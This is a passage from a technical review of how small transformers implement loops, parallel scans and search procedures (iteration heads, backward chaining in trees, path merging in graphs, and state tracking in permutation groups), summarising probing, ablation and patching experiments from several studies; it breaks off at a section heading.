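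The second test is essential, because a head that contributes little can take on almost any pattern without harm. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had one model write short programs that predict the attention patterns of a language model's heads from the text, then used the predicted patterns in place of the real ones. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. But in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, deleting the same heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the heads they replaced first were mostly doing very little. Their controls also show that a wrong pattern can do more damage than deleting the head, since programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads, far more than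 deletion did.

### The same heads with a different rule

If only the second MLP holds the rule, changing that MLP should be enough to change the task. Cabannes and colleagues took a model trained to copy and retrained only its second MLP on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 epochs. Copying never uses the previous state, but the residual stream still carries it, so the retrained MLP had both values it needed. In other settings, however, they found the rule spread across the second MLP, the weights that determine what the second head copies, and the output layer.

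They also tested whether a circuit learned on one task speeds up learning of another. With sequences of up to 16 inputs, learning parity from scratch took about 1,000 epochs. Models that first spent 200 epochs on the polynomial task needed fewer than 30 more to learn parity. These figures come from averages over 100 runs. The peakiness score showed that the second head's pattern had formed before the switch to parity.

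The researchers think training on parity starts slowly because the order of the bits doesn't matter, so many different circuits can solve the task and training is pulled towards several at once. Order does matter in the polynomial task, so fewer circuits can solve it. They suggest that computer code and mathematics in a language model's training data may likewise build circuits that other tasks can reuse. However, none of the three training schedules they compared began with an unrelated task, so some of the gain could have come from more general preparation, such as learning usable position codes.

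*Extrapolation by Association* (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a later study of a different kind of transfer, did include such controls. The study trained six-layer models to add numbers of up to 16 digits, together with related tasks on up to 32 digits, such as marking where a carry occurs. Models trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits, while those also trained on the related tasks could often add much longer numbers. The benefit disappeared when the companion task was just to copy the first number, so seeing longer inputs was not enough. Transfer was correlated with reuse of the same attention heads, which does not show that the reuse caused it. The results also differed considerably between seeds.

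### Other circuits that write the same states

Cabannes and colleagues also found models that solved the tasks in other ways. When they shrank the vectors, the first head still found the marker, but the second had trouble finding x_t, because the subtraction has to match many pairs of position codes to the right target, which is difficult in few dimensions. In some of these models, the second head attended only to every second position. The first layer can copy each input's predecessor alongside it, so that position 4, for example, holds both x_3 and x_4, and the second head has only half as many positions to locate. Such a model would score only about 0.5 on the second head's peakiness but still run a loop. In a model with three layers and two heads per layer, a similar circuit was spread over several heads and layers.

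Models can compute parity in still more ways. One-layer models learned to write correct parity states, which the iteration head cannot explain because its second head depends on a result from the first layer. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) analyses one way a single layer with a single head can do this. Its number of input bits is fixed, so the current position identifies the step, and the model doesn't need a marker or a subtraction. Cabannes and colleagues varied the length, so their one-layer models must have done something else. With vectors of 32 numbers, writing out the states could even hurt, since adding up 32 bits directly was easier to learn than subtracting positions. But on the polynomial task, two-layer models that wrote out their steps clearly did best.

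Sharply focused attention is not specific to loops either. In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024), four-layer models that wrote no intermediate steps learned a version of parity after many passes over the same data, and their attention also became concentrated on a few positions.

Cabannes and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of vector size and maximum length, and similar combinations sometimes gave quite different scores. So a clean pattern is evidence about the model that has it, but other models trained the same way may have learned something else.

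### From one small circuit to automata

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied larger models on harder tasks. A finite-state automaton is an iterative algorithm with finitely many states. The main model had 124 million weights, the same size as GPT-2 small. One task was to track which of the 60 even reorderings of five objects results from a series of moves. If a widely held conjecture is right, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for series of every length without writing out steps.

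Some of its attention heads carried the next move to the position of the latest state, as in the iteration head, and the last few MLPs computed the new state. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of a state and a move, and 60 of them lead to any given new state. Zhang, Du and colleagues matched 90% of the neurons in the last MLP to one such set of 60. The criterion was lenient, since a match needed an overlap score of only 0.2 (random neurons would average 0.017), but 15.5% of the neurons matched perfectly. Which neurons became active also depended almost entirely on the new state, whatever sequence of moves had led to it. These results describe F in more detail than the earlier study, which located the rule but did not examine how it worked.

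For longer sequences, the model also gathered information about the moves at the marker between the inputs and the states, and later positions read it from there. On a plot, this looks much like the first head's vertical line, but here the marker supplies information about the moves as well as a position to count from. This route worked together with direct attention from the latest state to the next move. When the researchers blocked that direct attention, a probe's accuracy at identifying the next move in the middle and later layers fell from above 0.9 to almost zero.

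Changing the written states is a more direct test of whether the loop runs through them. Accuracy fell to 1.7% when the latest state was false, but barely changed when only earlier states were false. This is expected if the model runs a loop, though accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model applied its rule to the false state or broke down. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) provides better evidence on this question. It replaced an intermediate result in multiplication and dynamic programming problems (which build an answer from stored partial results), and later steps and the final answer often changed to match.

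A model may carry the state in its internal vectors as well as in the written token. Zhang, Du and colleagues found that including false states in the training data raised accuracy from 1.7% to 89.6% when the latest written state was false. The model apparently learned to recover the correct state from its internal vector one position earlier, where it had computed that state before the false token replaced it. When they blocked attention to that position in the last layer, the probe no longer detected the correct next state. The same block made little difference in a model trained without false states.

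In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer model to replace its written chain with six internal vectors on a version of the polynomial task with remainders modulo 50. For problems with two or three updates, they could decode the intermediate states from these vectors. For problems with four or more, they could reliably decode only the last one or two states.

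The modulus also mattered. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so much of the earlier history becomes irrelevant and the model can rely on the last few steps. With a prime modulus, multiplying by anything except zero preserves all the information about the previous state. Accuracy fell with prime moduli, and the intermediate states became hard or impossible to decode. Liang and Pan therefore found no sustained loop on longer problems, even though the training was meant to transfer the written procedure into the vectors.

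### When the lookup fails

A loop over tokens can fail even when the model has learned the right rule, because the model cannot locate the next input. Zhang, Du and colleagues trained models without positional encodings on sequences of up to 20 moves. The models got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 87% at 22, 24% at 24 and none at 30. The neurons for the correct states also became less reliable beyond the training length.

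In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) trace failures of this kind to attention that is not focused enough. They prove that a one-layer transformer without position codes can learn to write out the states in LEGO problems. The model's attention pattern has two diagonals, one on the latest answer and one on the clause to apply next. The model can find the right clause by its variable names, so it doesn't need to subtract positions.

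How far the model can go beyond its training length depends on the task. In a group of six rotations, exactly one move takes any given state to any other. But if the state is which of five cups hides a coin, 24 of the 120 possible reorderings move the coin from the first cup to the second. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, this ambiguity leaves some attention on irrelevant clauses. Consistent with this, their model stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training length on the rotations but went only a limited distance beyond it on the cups. Training the model on its own longer chains, doubling the length each time, extended its range.

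A model copying text can find its place by matching the last few characters it wrote to the same characters in the source, or by counting from a marker, as the iteration head does. Long runs of one letter distinguish the two methods, because matching can't tell positions within the run apart. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier language models copy random strings almost perfectly but often stop early or run on when the string contains long repeats. Success at copying random text is therefore poor evidence of an iteration head.

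Guo and colleagues also designed a two-layer circuit that copies by position. The first layer measures the distance from a marker and stores it as remainders after division by several primes, and the second layer fetches the next character. In their trained models, the primes were 5, 7, 11 and 13, whose product is 5,005, so distances that differ by 5,005, such as 23 and 5,028, have identical remainders. The models were nearly perfect up to about length 5,005, but accuracy on random and moderately repetitive strings dropped sharply just beyond it. This failure at the predicted length is good evidence that the models were using these remainders, though the design relies on a form of position coding that most transformers lack.

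### Written lists in language models

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest counterpart in full language models. It tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on counting records scattered through passages of about 10,000 tokens. When the models reasoned in writing, they listed the records one by one, and just before each new item, certain heads attended mainly to the next record in the passage. Without written reasoning, heads spread their attention over many records at once. Four-layer transformers trained from scratch on a similar task developed the same two patterns, and reached 95% accuracy with written lists and 21% without.

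Ablating the heads that attended to the next record raised the failure rate on the next item by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 7 for random heads in the same layers. In Qwen, this required ablating 128 heads, far more than the single head per layer in the original circuit. Smaller ablations could easily miss such a mechanism. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing the top heads that read facts and rules from a prompt usually did little damage, possibly because other heads read the same information.

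Shan and colleagues then tested whether the models keep track of their place in the list. In unnumbered lists, they copied the internal state at the end of one item into the end of the item before it. If the models use this state to decide what comes next, they should skip an item. Qwen skipped one in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 when the researchers put back the original state. In all but one of the successful trials, the models then continued correctly from the new place.

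This is causal evidence that the models carry a state from one written item to the next, but the copied vectors contained the record's content as well as the count. The models may therefore keep their place by remembering the last record rather than by counting. Shan and colleagues do not determine which circuit updates the state after each lookup.

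## Can an ordinary stack of layers run a loop before it writes a token?

The models that Cabannes and colleagues trained could write down each state before computing the next. Brinkmann and colleagues studied a model that could not do this, because its task requires most of the computation to happen before the first token of the answer. If this model runs a loop, the loop has to run through its layers.

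### A path through a tree

The task is to find a path through a binary tree. In a tree, every node has exactly one parent, except the root, which has none. In a binary tree, each node has at most two children, and a node with no children is a leaf. Brinkmann and colleagues generated random binary trees of 16 nodes and listed each tree's 15 edges in shuffled order, writing the parent before the child in each edge. After the list came the goal, which was always a leaf, and then the root. The model had to write the path from the root to the goal.

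Going down a tree involves choices, because at a node with two children only one leads to the goal, but going up involves none. The simple method is therefore to start at the goal, move to the parent repeatedly until reaching the root, and then read the path in reverse. As a loop, s_0 is the goal and s_t is the parent of s_(t-1). Unlike parity, this loop takes no new input at each step and uses the same list of edges every time. But the model has to write first a node that is one of the last the loop reaches.

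The model was an untied transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 trees, a tiny fraction of those possible, it scored 99.7% on 15,000 trees that were not in its training data.

### One level per layer

Brinkmann and colleagues call the model's main procedure backward chaining. A small tree with four edges shows how it works:

2→9, 7→3, 5→2, 7→5; goal 9, root 7

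The correct path is 7, 5, 2, 9. For each edge, the first layer copies the parent into the child's position, so the position of the 9 in 2→9 holds both 9 and 2. It also copies the goal into the last position of the prompt, where the model will make its prediction. Each later layer's head finds the edge whose child is the node reached so far and copies that edge's parent to the last position.

| Layer | Where the head attends from the last position | What it copies | Climb so far |
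|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | The edge ending in 9 | 2 | 9, 2 |
| 3 | The edge ending in 2 | 5 | 9, 2, 5 |
| 4 | The edge ending in 5 | 7 | 9, 2, 5, 7 |

The climb has reached the root, and the node just below it is 5, so the model writes 5. The next forward pass starts at 9 again but climbs only to 5, and the model writes 2. With six layers, the model can climb five edges, since the first layer only prepares the list.

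Brinkmann and colleagues use the name "deduction heads" for the heads that do the climbing. They resemble induction heads, a common type in language models. If A was followed by B earlier in a sequence, an induction head retrieves B when A appears again. A deduction head instead retrieves A when B appears again.

The researchers could read much of this directly from the weights of the first two layers. Multiplying the first head's weights by the position codes showed that each child's position attends most strongly to the position just before it, which holds the parent. In later layers the MLPs make such calculations intractable, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

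Probes confirmed the preparation step. They were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missed predictions. For identifying the full edge from the child's position, F1 rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. From the parent's position it reached only 0.19, as expected, because the parent comes before the child and cannot receive information from it. For identifying the goal from the positions where the model writes the path, F1 rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

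### Swapping heads between trees

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the climb itself with causal scrubbing. If the explanation is right, the head in layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal, which is node 5 in the example, and nothing else that matters. Its output should then be interchangeable with its output on any other tree where node 5 is two edges above the goal, even if the goal and the rest of the tree differ. The researchers made the corresponding swap for the head in each layer and measured how much of the model's performance remained.

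For paths of up to five edges, close to 100% survived. This is strong evidence about what the heads' outputs represent, but an idle head would also pass the test. Some heads should be idle on short paths. For instance, the head in layer 6 does not act as a deduction head when the root is four edges above the goal.

On longer paths, the same explanation still accounted for most of the behaviour of the first four heads. But swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the model give wrong answers with high confidence, so on these paths those two heads must do something other than take one more step up the tree.

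### When the goal is too far away

A 16-node tree can have a path of up to 15 edges, three times as many as the model can climb in one forward pass. On long paths, the model also uses the results of other climbs, which run in parallel at tokens elsewhere in the prompt. These tokens hold nothing the model still needs. They include commas and parent nodes that the first layer has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call them register tokens because the model uses them as working memory.

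Suppose the root is eight edges above the goal. By layer 4, the last position has climbed three edges. If a register started at the third node above the goal, it has meanwhile climbed to the sixth, and the last position can copy that whole stretch in layer 5. If another register has climbed from the fifth node to the eighth, the last position can copy that stretch in layer 6 and reach the root. The model finds stretches that fit together by matching the nodes they share.

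This resembles a parallel scan, since the model joins pieces of the path that it computed separately. But a scan divides its input into pieces that always cover the whole input, while the pieces here may not cover the whole path. The registers come before the goal in the prompt, so their computations cannot depend on it. Each register usually starts from one particular node, such as node 6 for the register at position 36, and switches to another if that node is a leaf or appears later in the list. Node numbers are random, so node 6 can be anywhere in the tree, and its ancestors may not help with the path to the goal.

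The researchers worked out from the attention patterns which stretch of path to expect in the registers. A linear probe could read that stretch from the registers after layer 4 with an F1 score of about 0.93.

To check whether the model uses these stretches, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the registers' contents after layer 4 with those from another tree, at points where the model had to choose between two children. They repeated the test ten times with 1,000 samples each. The swap had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five, and a significant effect beyond that. Five edges is close to the longest distance the simple climb should cover. Even on longer paths, the registers did not fully determine the answer.

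### A rule for avoiding dead ends

Part of the remainder comes from a rule of thumb in the last two layers, which favours children of the current node that have children of their own. The two heads attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to raises the score of its parent and lowers the score of its child. Nodes already on the path also get lower scores.

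In the example, with the model at node 7, the heads skip 7→3 and 7→5. Edge 5→2 raises 5 and lowers 2, and edge 2→9 raises 2 and lowers 9. Overall, 5 goes up, 9 goes down, and 2 and 3 stay roughly where they were. The rule correctly picks 5, but it doesn't use the goal, so it would also pick 5 if the goal were 3.

The rule works best on long paths, where it is most needed. A path of 12 edges uses 13 of the 16 nodes, so side branches are short and a wrong turn usually leads straight to a leaf. Probes could identify the current node's children only near the end of the network, with an F1 score of 0 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6.

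When the researchers repeated the scrubbing experiment without disturbing what the last two heads read from the edges and the registers, the model kept most of its performance on paths of all lengths. This locates the remaining computation, but it is a weaker test than the first because it didn't swap the parts in question.

One set of weights can therefore hold a loop, a partly parallel method and a heuristic, and the mix depends on how far away the goal is. Brinkmann and colleagues found this change of method by separating their results by path length. The model's overall accuracy of 99.7% does not reveal it. A scrubbing score averaged over all trees wouldn't either, because it would show only that the explanation of the last two heads is incomplete.

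### How far the finding carries

The researchers trained the model on shuffled edges but analysed it only on lists that run backward, from the leaves to the root. The order matters most for the registers, because a register can read only the edges listed before it. Preliminary checks on other orders suggested similar mechanisms with different registers. The researchers also studied only one small model, and they gave each node two tokens, one as a parent and one as a child, which makes edges easier to look up.

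A replication by Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, removes some of these doubts. They started from the original code and found that it measured accuracy per token, although the original paper describes exact matches of whole paths, and that the generated trees had a statistical bias. They corrected both problems, dropped the separate parent and child tokens, and trained a model of the same size that got 99.9% of complete paths right. They report that the original findings held.

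Maltoni and Ferrara then tested whether the depth was necessary. A two-layer model without MLPs reached only 54% accuracy on root-to-goal paths after 50 epochs. When they had the model write the path from the goal up to the root instead, the same design reached 99.7% after two epochs. In that direction, each node the model writes is the next state of the loop, so it needs only one lookup per token.

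Training on whole paths also seems to help a deep model learn the internal climb. The model has to climb only one edge to write the last node of a path, but it may have to climb almost the entire tree to write the first node after the root. Every training example therefore contains easy and hard cases, which Maltoni and Ferrara compare to a curriculum. In another test, they removed an edge and instead asked for a single yes or no on whether the root still led to the goal. Models reached 80–90% on the biased trees but failed to learn the task without the bias.

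A similar bias affected a related task, in which the model had to answer yes or no to whether five rules such as A→B linked one letter to another. In an early version, the negative examples always contained one more distinct letter than the positive ones, and a two-layer model learned to count letters. After the researchers removed this clue, even a six-layer model only memorised its training examples and guessed on new ones, although it had enough layers to follow a chain of five rules.

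### Searching from every node at once

In a tree, each node has only one parent, so there is only one way to climb from any node. Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used directed graphs without cycles, in which a node can have several parents and several routes can lead to the goal. Their model had to output only the next node on a route from a start node to the goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of search steps the model needs to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

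The training graphs heavily affected what the model learned. Simple random graphs mostly have a lookahead of one or two, and a model trained on them did poorly at lookaheads as small as five. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a balanced set in which all lookaheads up to 20 were equally common and simple clues, such as the number of edges at a node, did not reveal the answer. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these examples was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes.

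To find out how it did this, they developed a method that reconstructs the computation for one input at a time, working back from the answer. Starting at the last layer, they set each attention weight to zero or raised it to the largest value in its row, and marked the weights whose change lowered the score of the model's answer. They needed to raise weights as well because some heads attended to every position except one, and conveyed information by which position they left out. They then marked weights in earlier layers that affected either the answer or the weights already marked. Next, they replaced node names with unused ones and blanked out position codes to see which parts of the input each marked weight depended on. Finally, they traced the connections forward from the input and kept only those that led to the answer and whose required information they had shown to have arrived.

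The resulting diagrams fitted a procedure that Saparov and colleagues call path merging. Each node's position stores a set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges this set with the set of a node at its edge. In the chain A→B→C→D→E, A's set first contains B, and C's contains D. The next merge adds C to A's set and E to C's. One more merge adds E to A's set. The distance covered can double with each layer, as in a parallel scan, and the search runs from every node at once, including nodes that are not on the route.

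Saparov and colleagues counted an input as explained only if they could follow every node on the route through an unbroken series of merges to the output. They tested 2,000 inputs, and path merging explained almost all of them in the trained models but not in an untrained one. They discarded operations that were neither merges nor copies from nodes reachable from the start or the goal, so the test shows that a complete merging route exists but not that the model uses nothing else. They accept that other algorithms or heuristics may operate alongside path merging.

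The model also merged less efficiently than it could have, with many merges combining smaller sets than the largest available. The researchers point out that training did not reward larger merges, because the model had more layers than it needed. They use this to explain why a model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also succeeded at 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

Both studies used six layers with one head each, yet one model mainly climbed from the goal and the other merged paths everywhere. Two differences in set-up may explain this, though neither study tested them. First, Saparov and colleagues let every position read the whole prompt, while Brinkmann and colleagues let each position read only what came before it. Second, most lookaheads in the balanced set exceeded the number of layers, so a loop that took one step per layer would have failed on most of the training data. The trees also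 contained paths too long for the model to trace, but the leaf rule gave it a simple way to guess on those, whereas the balanced graphs were designed to keep such guesses from working.

### Larger graphs

The same training became unreliable as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models with 14 seeds for each maximum graph size, using 236 million examples per run. The share of seeds that learned the task fell almost to zero for the larger graphs. Making the models bigger did not solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, bigger models reached an early plateau sooner, but model size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to get past it.

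Letting the models write out their search helped only partly. In one version, the model carried out a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it gets stuck and then backs up to try another. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples, but each example took so much more computation that the advantage disappeared.

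Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers will not learn robust search through standard training. Their conclusion extrapolates far from small models trained on a single task, and they acknowledge that much larger models or a different curriculum might succeed. The experiments show that a stack of layers can implement a search procedure, though training only sometimes produces one.

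### When training finds the procedure

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for such failures based on whether the training problems fit within the model's depth. Their task is to decide which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this perfectly if connected nodes are never more than 3^L steps apart, and that with non-negative weights it cannot handle longer distances.

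In this model, attention triples the distance rather than doubling it. Suppose each node stores information about every node within k steps. Attention can link two nodes whose stored regions overlap, and these may be up to 2k steps apart. The first node then copies the second's information, which covers nodes up to k steps further away, for a total of 3k.

By this measure, a standard two-layer transformer should be able to detect connections between nodes up to nine steps apart. Ye and colleagues trained one on random graphs of 20 nodes, and it was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But it failed almost completely on two separate chains of ten nodes each, even though no connected pair in them is more than nine steps apart. They attribute such failures to a heuristic that calls two nodes connected if both have many neighbours, which is usually right for random graphs.

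In the simplified model, Ye and colleagues could separate the weights that follow edges from those that count neighbours, and prove how training changes each. Training on graphs that the model can solve by following edges suppresses the counting, because counting produces false connections and isn't needed. Training on connected graphs with paths too long for the model to follow strengthens the counting, because following edges cannot link all the nodes. When the researchers removed the graphs with overlong paths, the standard two-layer transformer also solved the two chains. Removing too many graphs hurt performance, since one-layer models trained only on very short distances failed on longer ones that they could have handled.

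The leaf rule in Brinkmann and colleagues' model fits this account because it matters most on paths too long to climb. But the comparison is only suggestive, since the proof concerns a different task and a simpler architecture.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary training finds the procedure for tracing paths in trees if the model can write out its steps. A single layer with one head is enough to write the path from goal to root. To write the path from root to goal, the model uses two heads, first writing the path from goal to root and then copying it in reverse. One head finds the next node, while the other tracks the direction and switches it when the model reaches the root.

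Yang and colleagues show that gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches this solution from all-zero weights. The training trees all have the same regular shape, but the trained model also works on trees of other shapes, as long as their node names come from the same set. In an experiment with 1,024 test trees whose nodes had zero to three children, the error fell towards zero, as the proof predicts. The input format makes the task easier because it supplies each edge as a single vector containing both parent and child. In Brinkmann and colleagues' model, the first layer had to join them.

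Ma and Sojoudi (2026) argue in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that path-finding in trees hardly involves search, since at most one path connects any two nodes. They study depth-first search on directed graphs, where the model must keep track of visited nodes and back out of dead ends. They find that two layers are the fewest that can do this efficiently. The first copies information from the preceding token, much as in Brinkmann and colleagues' model, so that the second can look up an edge by its source. A single layer has to do both jobs at once, and on dense graphs with N nodes, the information it must be able to deliver to one position grows with N². With two layers, about N log N is enough for each.

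With more layers, the model can look ahead before it chooses a branch. Ma and Sojoudi construct k-layer models, for any k ≥ 3, that look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. They also prove that training can produce the depth-first search and that the learned search works on new graphs, but only for the two-layer model, with carefully chosen training data and every step of the search written out. Neither this proof nor the one by Yang and colleagues covers a deep stack that learns to climb a tree before it writes anything.

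## When a step-by-step task also has a parallel solution, which one do transformers learn?

A parallel scan works for any process with finitely many states because it can merge two changes of state into one without knowing which state they will act on. For example, in a corridor of three cells, the instruction "move right if possible" moves a person from cell 1 to cell 2 or from cell 2 to cell 3, and leaves a person in cell 3 there. A network can store this as the list 2, 3, 3. Merging two such moves gives the list 3, 3, 3, which means the person ends in cell 3 from any starting cell.

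Liu and colleagues build their general scan from such lists, and it needs about log2(n) layers for n inputs. Each list has one entry per state, so the vectors must widen with the number of states but not with the length of the input. A loop and a scan can both solve every such task, so the question is which one transformers learn.

### Eight moves as a chain and as a tree

The triangle moves of D3 show the difference. To combine two moves, add their subscripts if the first move is a rotation, or subtract the second subscript from the first if the first move is a flip, and take the remainder after dividing by three. Two moves of the same kind give a rotation, and two of different kinds give a flip. Suppose the input is:

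r1, s0, r2, s1, s0, r1, r2, r2

A loop starts at r1 and adds one move at a time, going through s1, s2, r1, s1, s0 and s1 before it ends at s2. This takes seven compositions, and each depends on the result of the one before. A tree also needs seven compositions but does them in three rounds.

| Round | Compositions | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 · s0, r2 · s1, s0 · r1, r2 · r2 | s1, s0, s2, r1 |
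| 2 | s1 · s0, s2 · r1 | r1, s1 |
| 3 | r1 · s1 | s2 |

The loop and the scan give the same answer because composition is associative, so the moves can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. If the model has to report the state after every move, each position builds its own tree and shares partial results with its neighbours, which still takes three rounds. For 100 moves, the loop needs 99 sequential steps and the scan needs seven.

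### Groups that break down into counters

A transformer can carry out some processes with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The two rounds of counting described earlier solve the triangle task this way. They use a counter with two values and a counter with three, and the first determines the direction of the second. Once the model has computed the first counter's value at every position, it can work out every step of the second and add them all up at once.

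A group is solvable if it breaks down into counters like these, each with steps that depend only on the input and the counters before it. The 24 ways to reorder four objects (the group S4) break down into counters with 2, 3, 2 and 2 values. Parity splits the 120 ways to reorder five objects (the group S5) into 60 even ones and 60 odd ones. The even ones form the group A5, which is not a single counter and does not break down any further, so neither S5 nor A5 is solvable.

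Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any solvable process with a depth that depends on the number of states but not on the length of the input. However, the required width can grow exponentially with the number of states. The proof uses a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which splits a solvable process into counters and memory cells that an input can overwrite, but the theorem does not provide a method for finding the split.

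*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) expresses these distinctions as lines of code. Setting x to 4 overwrites a memory cell, and x = x + 5 advances a counter, so both are solvable if x has finitely many values. Copying one variable's value to another, as in a swap of x and y, belongs to the general case. Swaps among five variables can produce every reordering in S5.

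The limit for S5 rests on the unproved claim that TC0 ≠ NC1, which *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) calls the standard conjecture. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by constant-depth circuits whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are on. NC1 is the class that can be solved by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Fixed-depth transformers with realistic numerical precision stay within TC0, while Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking S5 is as hard as any problem in NC1. If a fixed-depth transformer of reasonable width could track S5 at every length, the two classes would therefore be equal. Even if the conjecture is true, it only limits what a model can do on arbitrarily long inputs. A 12-layer model still has enough layers for a seven-round scan over 100 moves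 in S5.

### What shallow models learn

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 finite-state tasks, including A5 and S5. Each input was a random sequence of length 100. For every task, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. The models could not have memorised the answers, because they saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible. They also could not have run a loop at one step per layer, because 100 steps would need far more than 16 layers.

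The best of 20 runs shows what transformers can learn, but not what they usually learn. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as training continued. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that transformers failed to learn the non-solvable tasks even at the lengths they trained on.

A model with too few layers to run a loop must use some shortcut, but the layer count doesn't show which one. On parity, the transformer's accuracy fell when the test lists contained an unusual number of 1s. This is consistent with a model that counts the 1s and has learned which totals are even only for totals that were common in training. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a state one input at a time, made no errors on the same lists.

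For the corridor, there is some evidence from inside the models. Once a person hits a wall, their earlier moves no longer affect where they are, so a model can find the latest contact with a wall and add up the moves since then. This takes two layers, whatever the length of the corridor or the input. In a trained model, Liu and colleagues found heads that spread their attention evenly, as adding up requires, and fourth-layer heads that picked out contacts with each wall. They looked only at attention patterns and do not claim that their models match the constructions in their proofs.

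### Four candidate algorithms

Li and colleagues compared the internal values of trained models with the predictions of four algorithms. The models read sequences of 100 reorderings of three objects (S3, the same group as D3) or five (S5), and had to give the current order after each one. These answers did not go back into the input, so the models could not run a loop by reading their own earlier answers. The main experiments fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text, on about 900,000 sequences for 20 epochs. Other experiments used GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes, with and without earlier training on text.

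The sequential algorithm is the loop across layers. The parallel algorithm is the constant-depth method, which exists for S3. If the conjecture holds, no such method works for S5 at every length. The associative algorithm is the scan. Li and colleagues added a hybrid they had not seen proposed before, the parity-associative algorithm. It computes the parity of every state in the early layers by counting odd moves, then uses a scan to find the rest of each state.

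The triangle task shows how such a hybrid could work. Flips are odd and rotations are even, so parity determines whether the answer is a flip or a rotation, and the scan only has to find the subscript. In the last round of the tree above, the model would join r1 and s1. Because the first stretch is even, the model would add the subscripts and get 2. The whole input contains three flips, so the answer is odd and must be s2. Li and colleagues leave open the exact rule for combining the remainders, because different runs seemed to represent them differently.

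The table adds the hybrid, and a second probe that reads only the parity of the state, to the predictions given earlier.

| Algorithm | State probe | Parity probe | Prefix needed to restore the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Readable states increase steadily with depth | Improves with the state probe, or stays flat | Grows by one position per layer |
| Parallel | Perfect within a few layers | Perfect within a few layers | Whole sequence after those layers |
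| Associative | Readable states double per layer | Improves with the state probe, or stays flat | Doubles per layer |
| Parity-associative | Readable states double per layer | Perfect within a few layers | Depends on whether parity changed |

In the hybrid, the result of prefix patching depends on whether changing the first move changes the parity of the final state. If the parity stays the same, patching has to restore only the scan's part of the computation, and the prefix it must restore doubles in length with each layer. If the parity changes, the wrong parity has already reached the last position after the early layers, so restoring anything less than the whole sequence gives a state of the wrong parity. When the two cases are averaged, the plot should have a middle region where patching restores about half of the answer.

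### Two mechanisms, neither of them a loop

On both S3 and S5, some models matched the associative algorithm and others the parity-associative one. A model with the patching pattern of one algorithm always had its probing pattern too. No model showed the pattern of a loop or of the fully parallel method, although the parallel method would have worked for S3.

In parity-associative models trained on S3, parity became readable around the second layer. At that depth, a probe for the full state gave the correct state a probability of about one third, as expected if the layer encodes parity but does not distinguish among the three states that share it. Near the last layer, the average vectors for the six states formed a triangular prism. Parity varied along the prism's length, and each corner of its triangular cross-section corresponded to a pair of states. The arrangement for S5 was less tidy.

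The attention patterns differed too. Counting odd moves requires heads that attend to them, so Li and colleagues tested every length up to 80 moves for S3 and 50 for S5, and measured the percentage of lengths at which each head gave odd moves significantly more attention than even ones. The two highest-scoring heads in the parity-associative models reached 90% and 86% on S3, and 84% and 81% on S5. No head in the associative models exceeded 6%. These models had branching attention patterns in which each layer reached further back. The branches crossed and overlapped, which might mean that several trees share the same heads.

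Li and colleagues caution that their signatures are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient. The evidence is strongest for the overall shape of the computation. Each position draws on a stretch of input that roughly doubles in length with depth, and some models compute parity separately. The evidence is much weaker on how a model combines two stretches, since one model could use a general rule and another a partly memorised table.

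### Which mechanism holds up better

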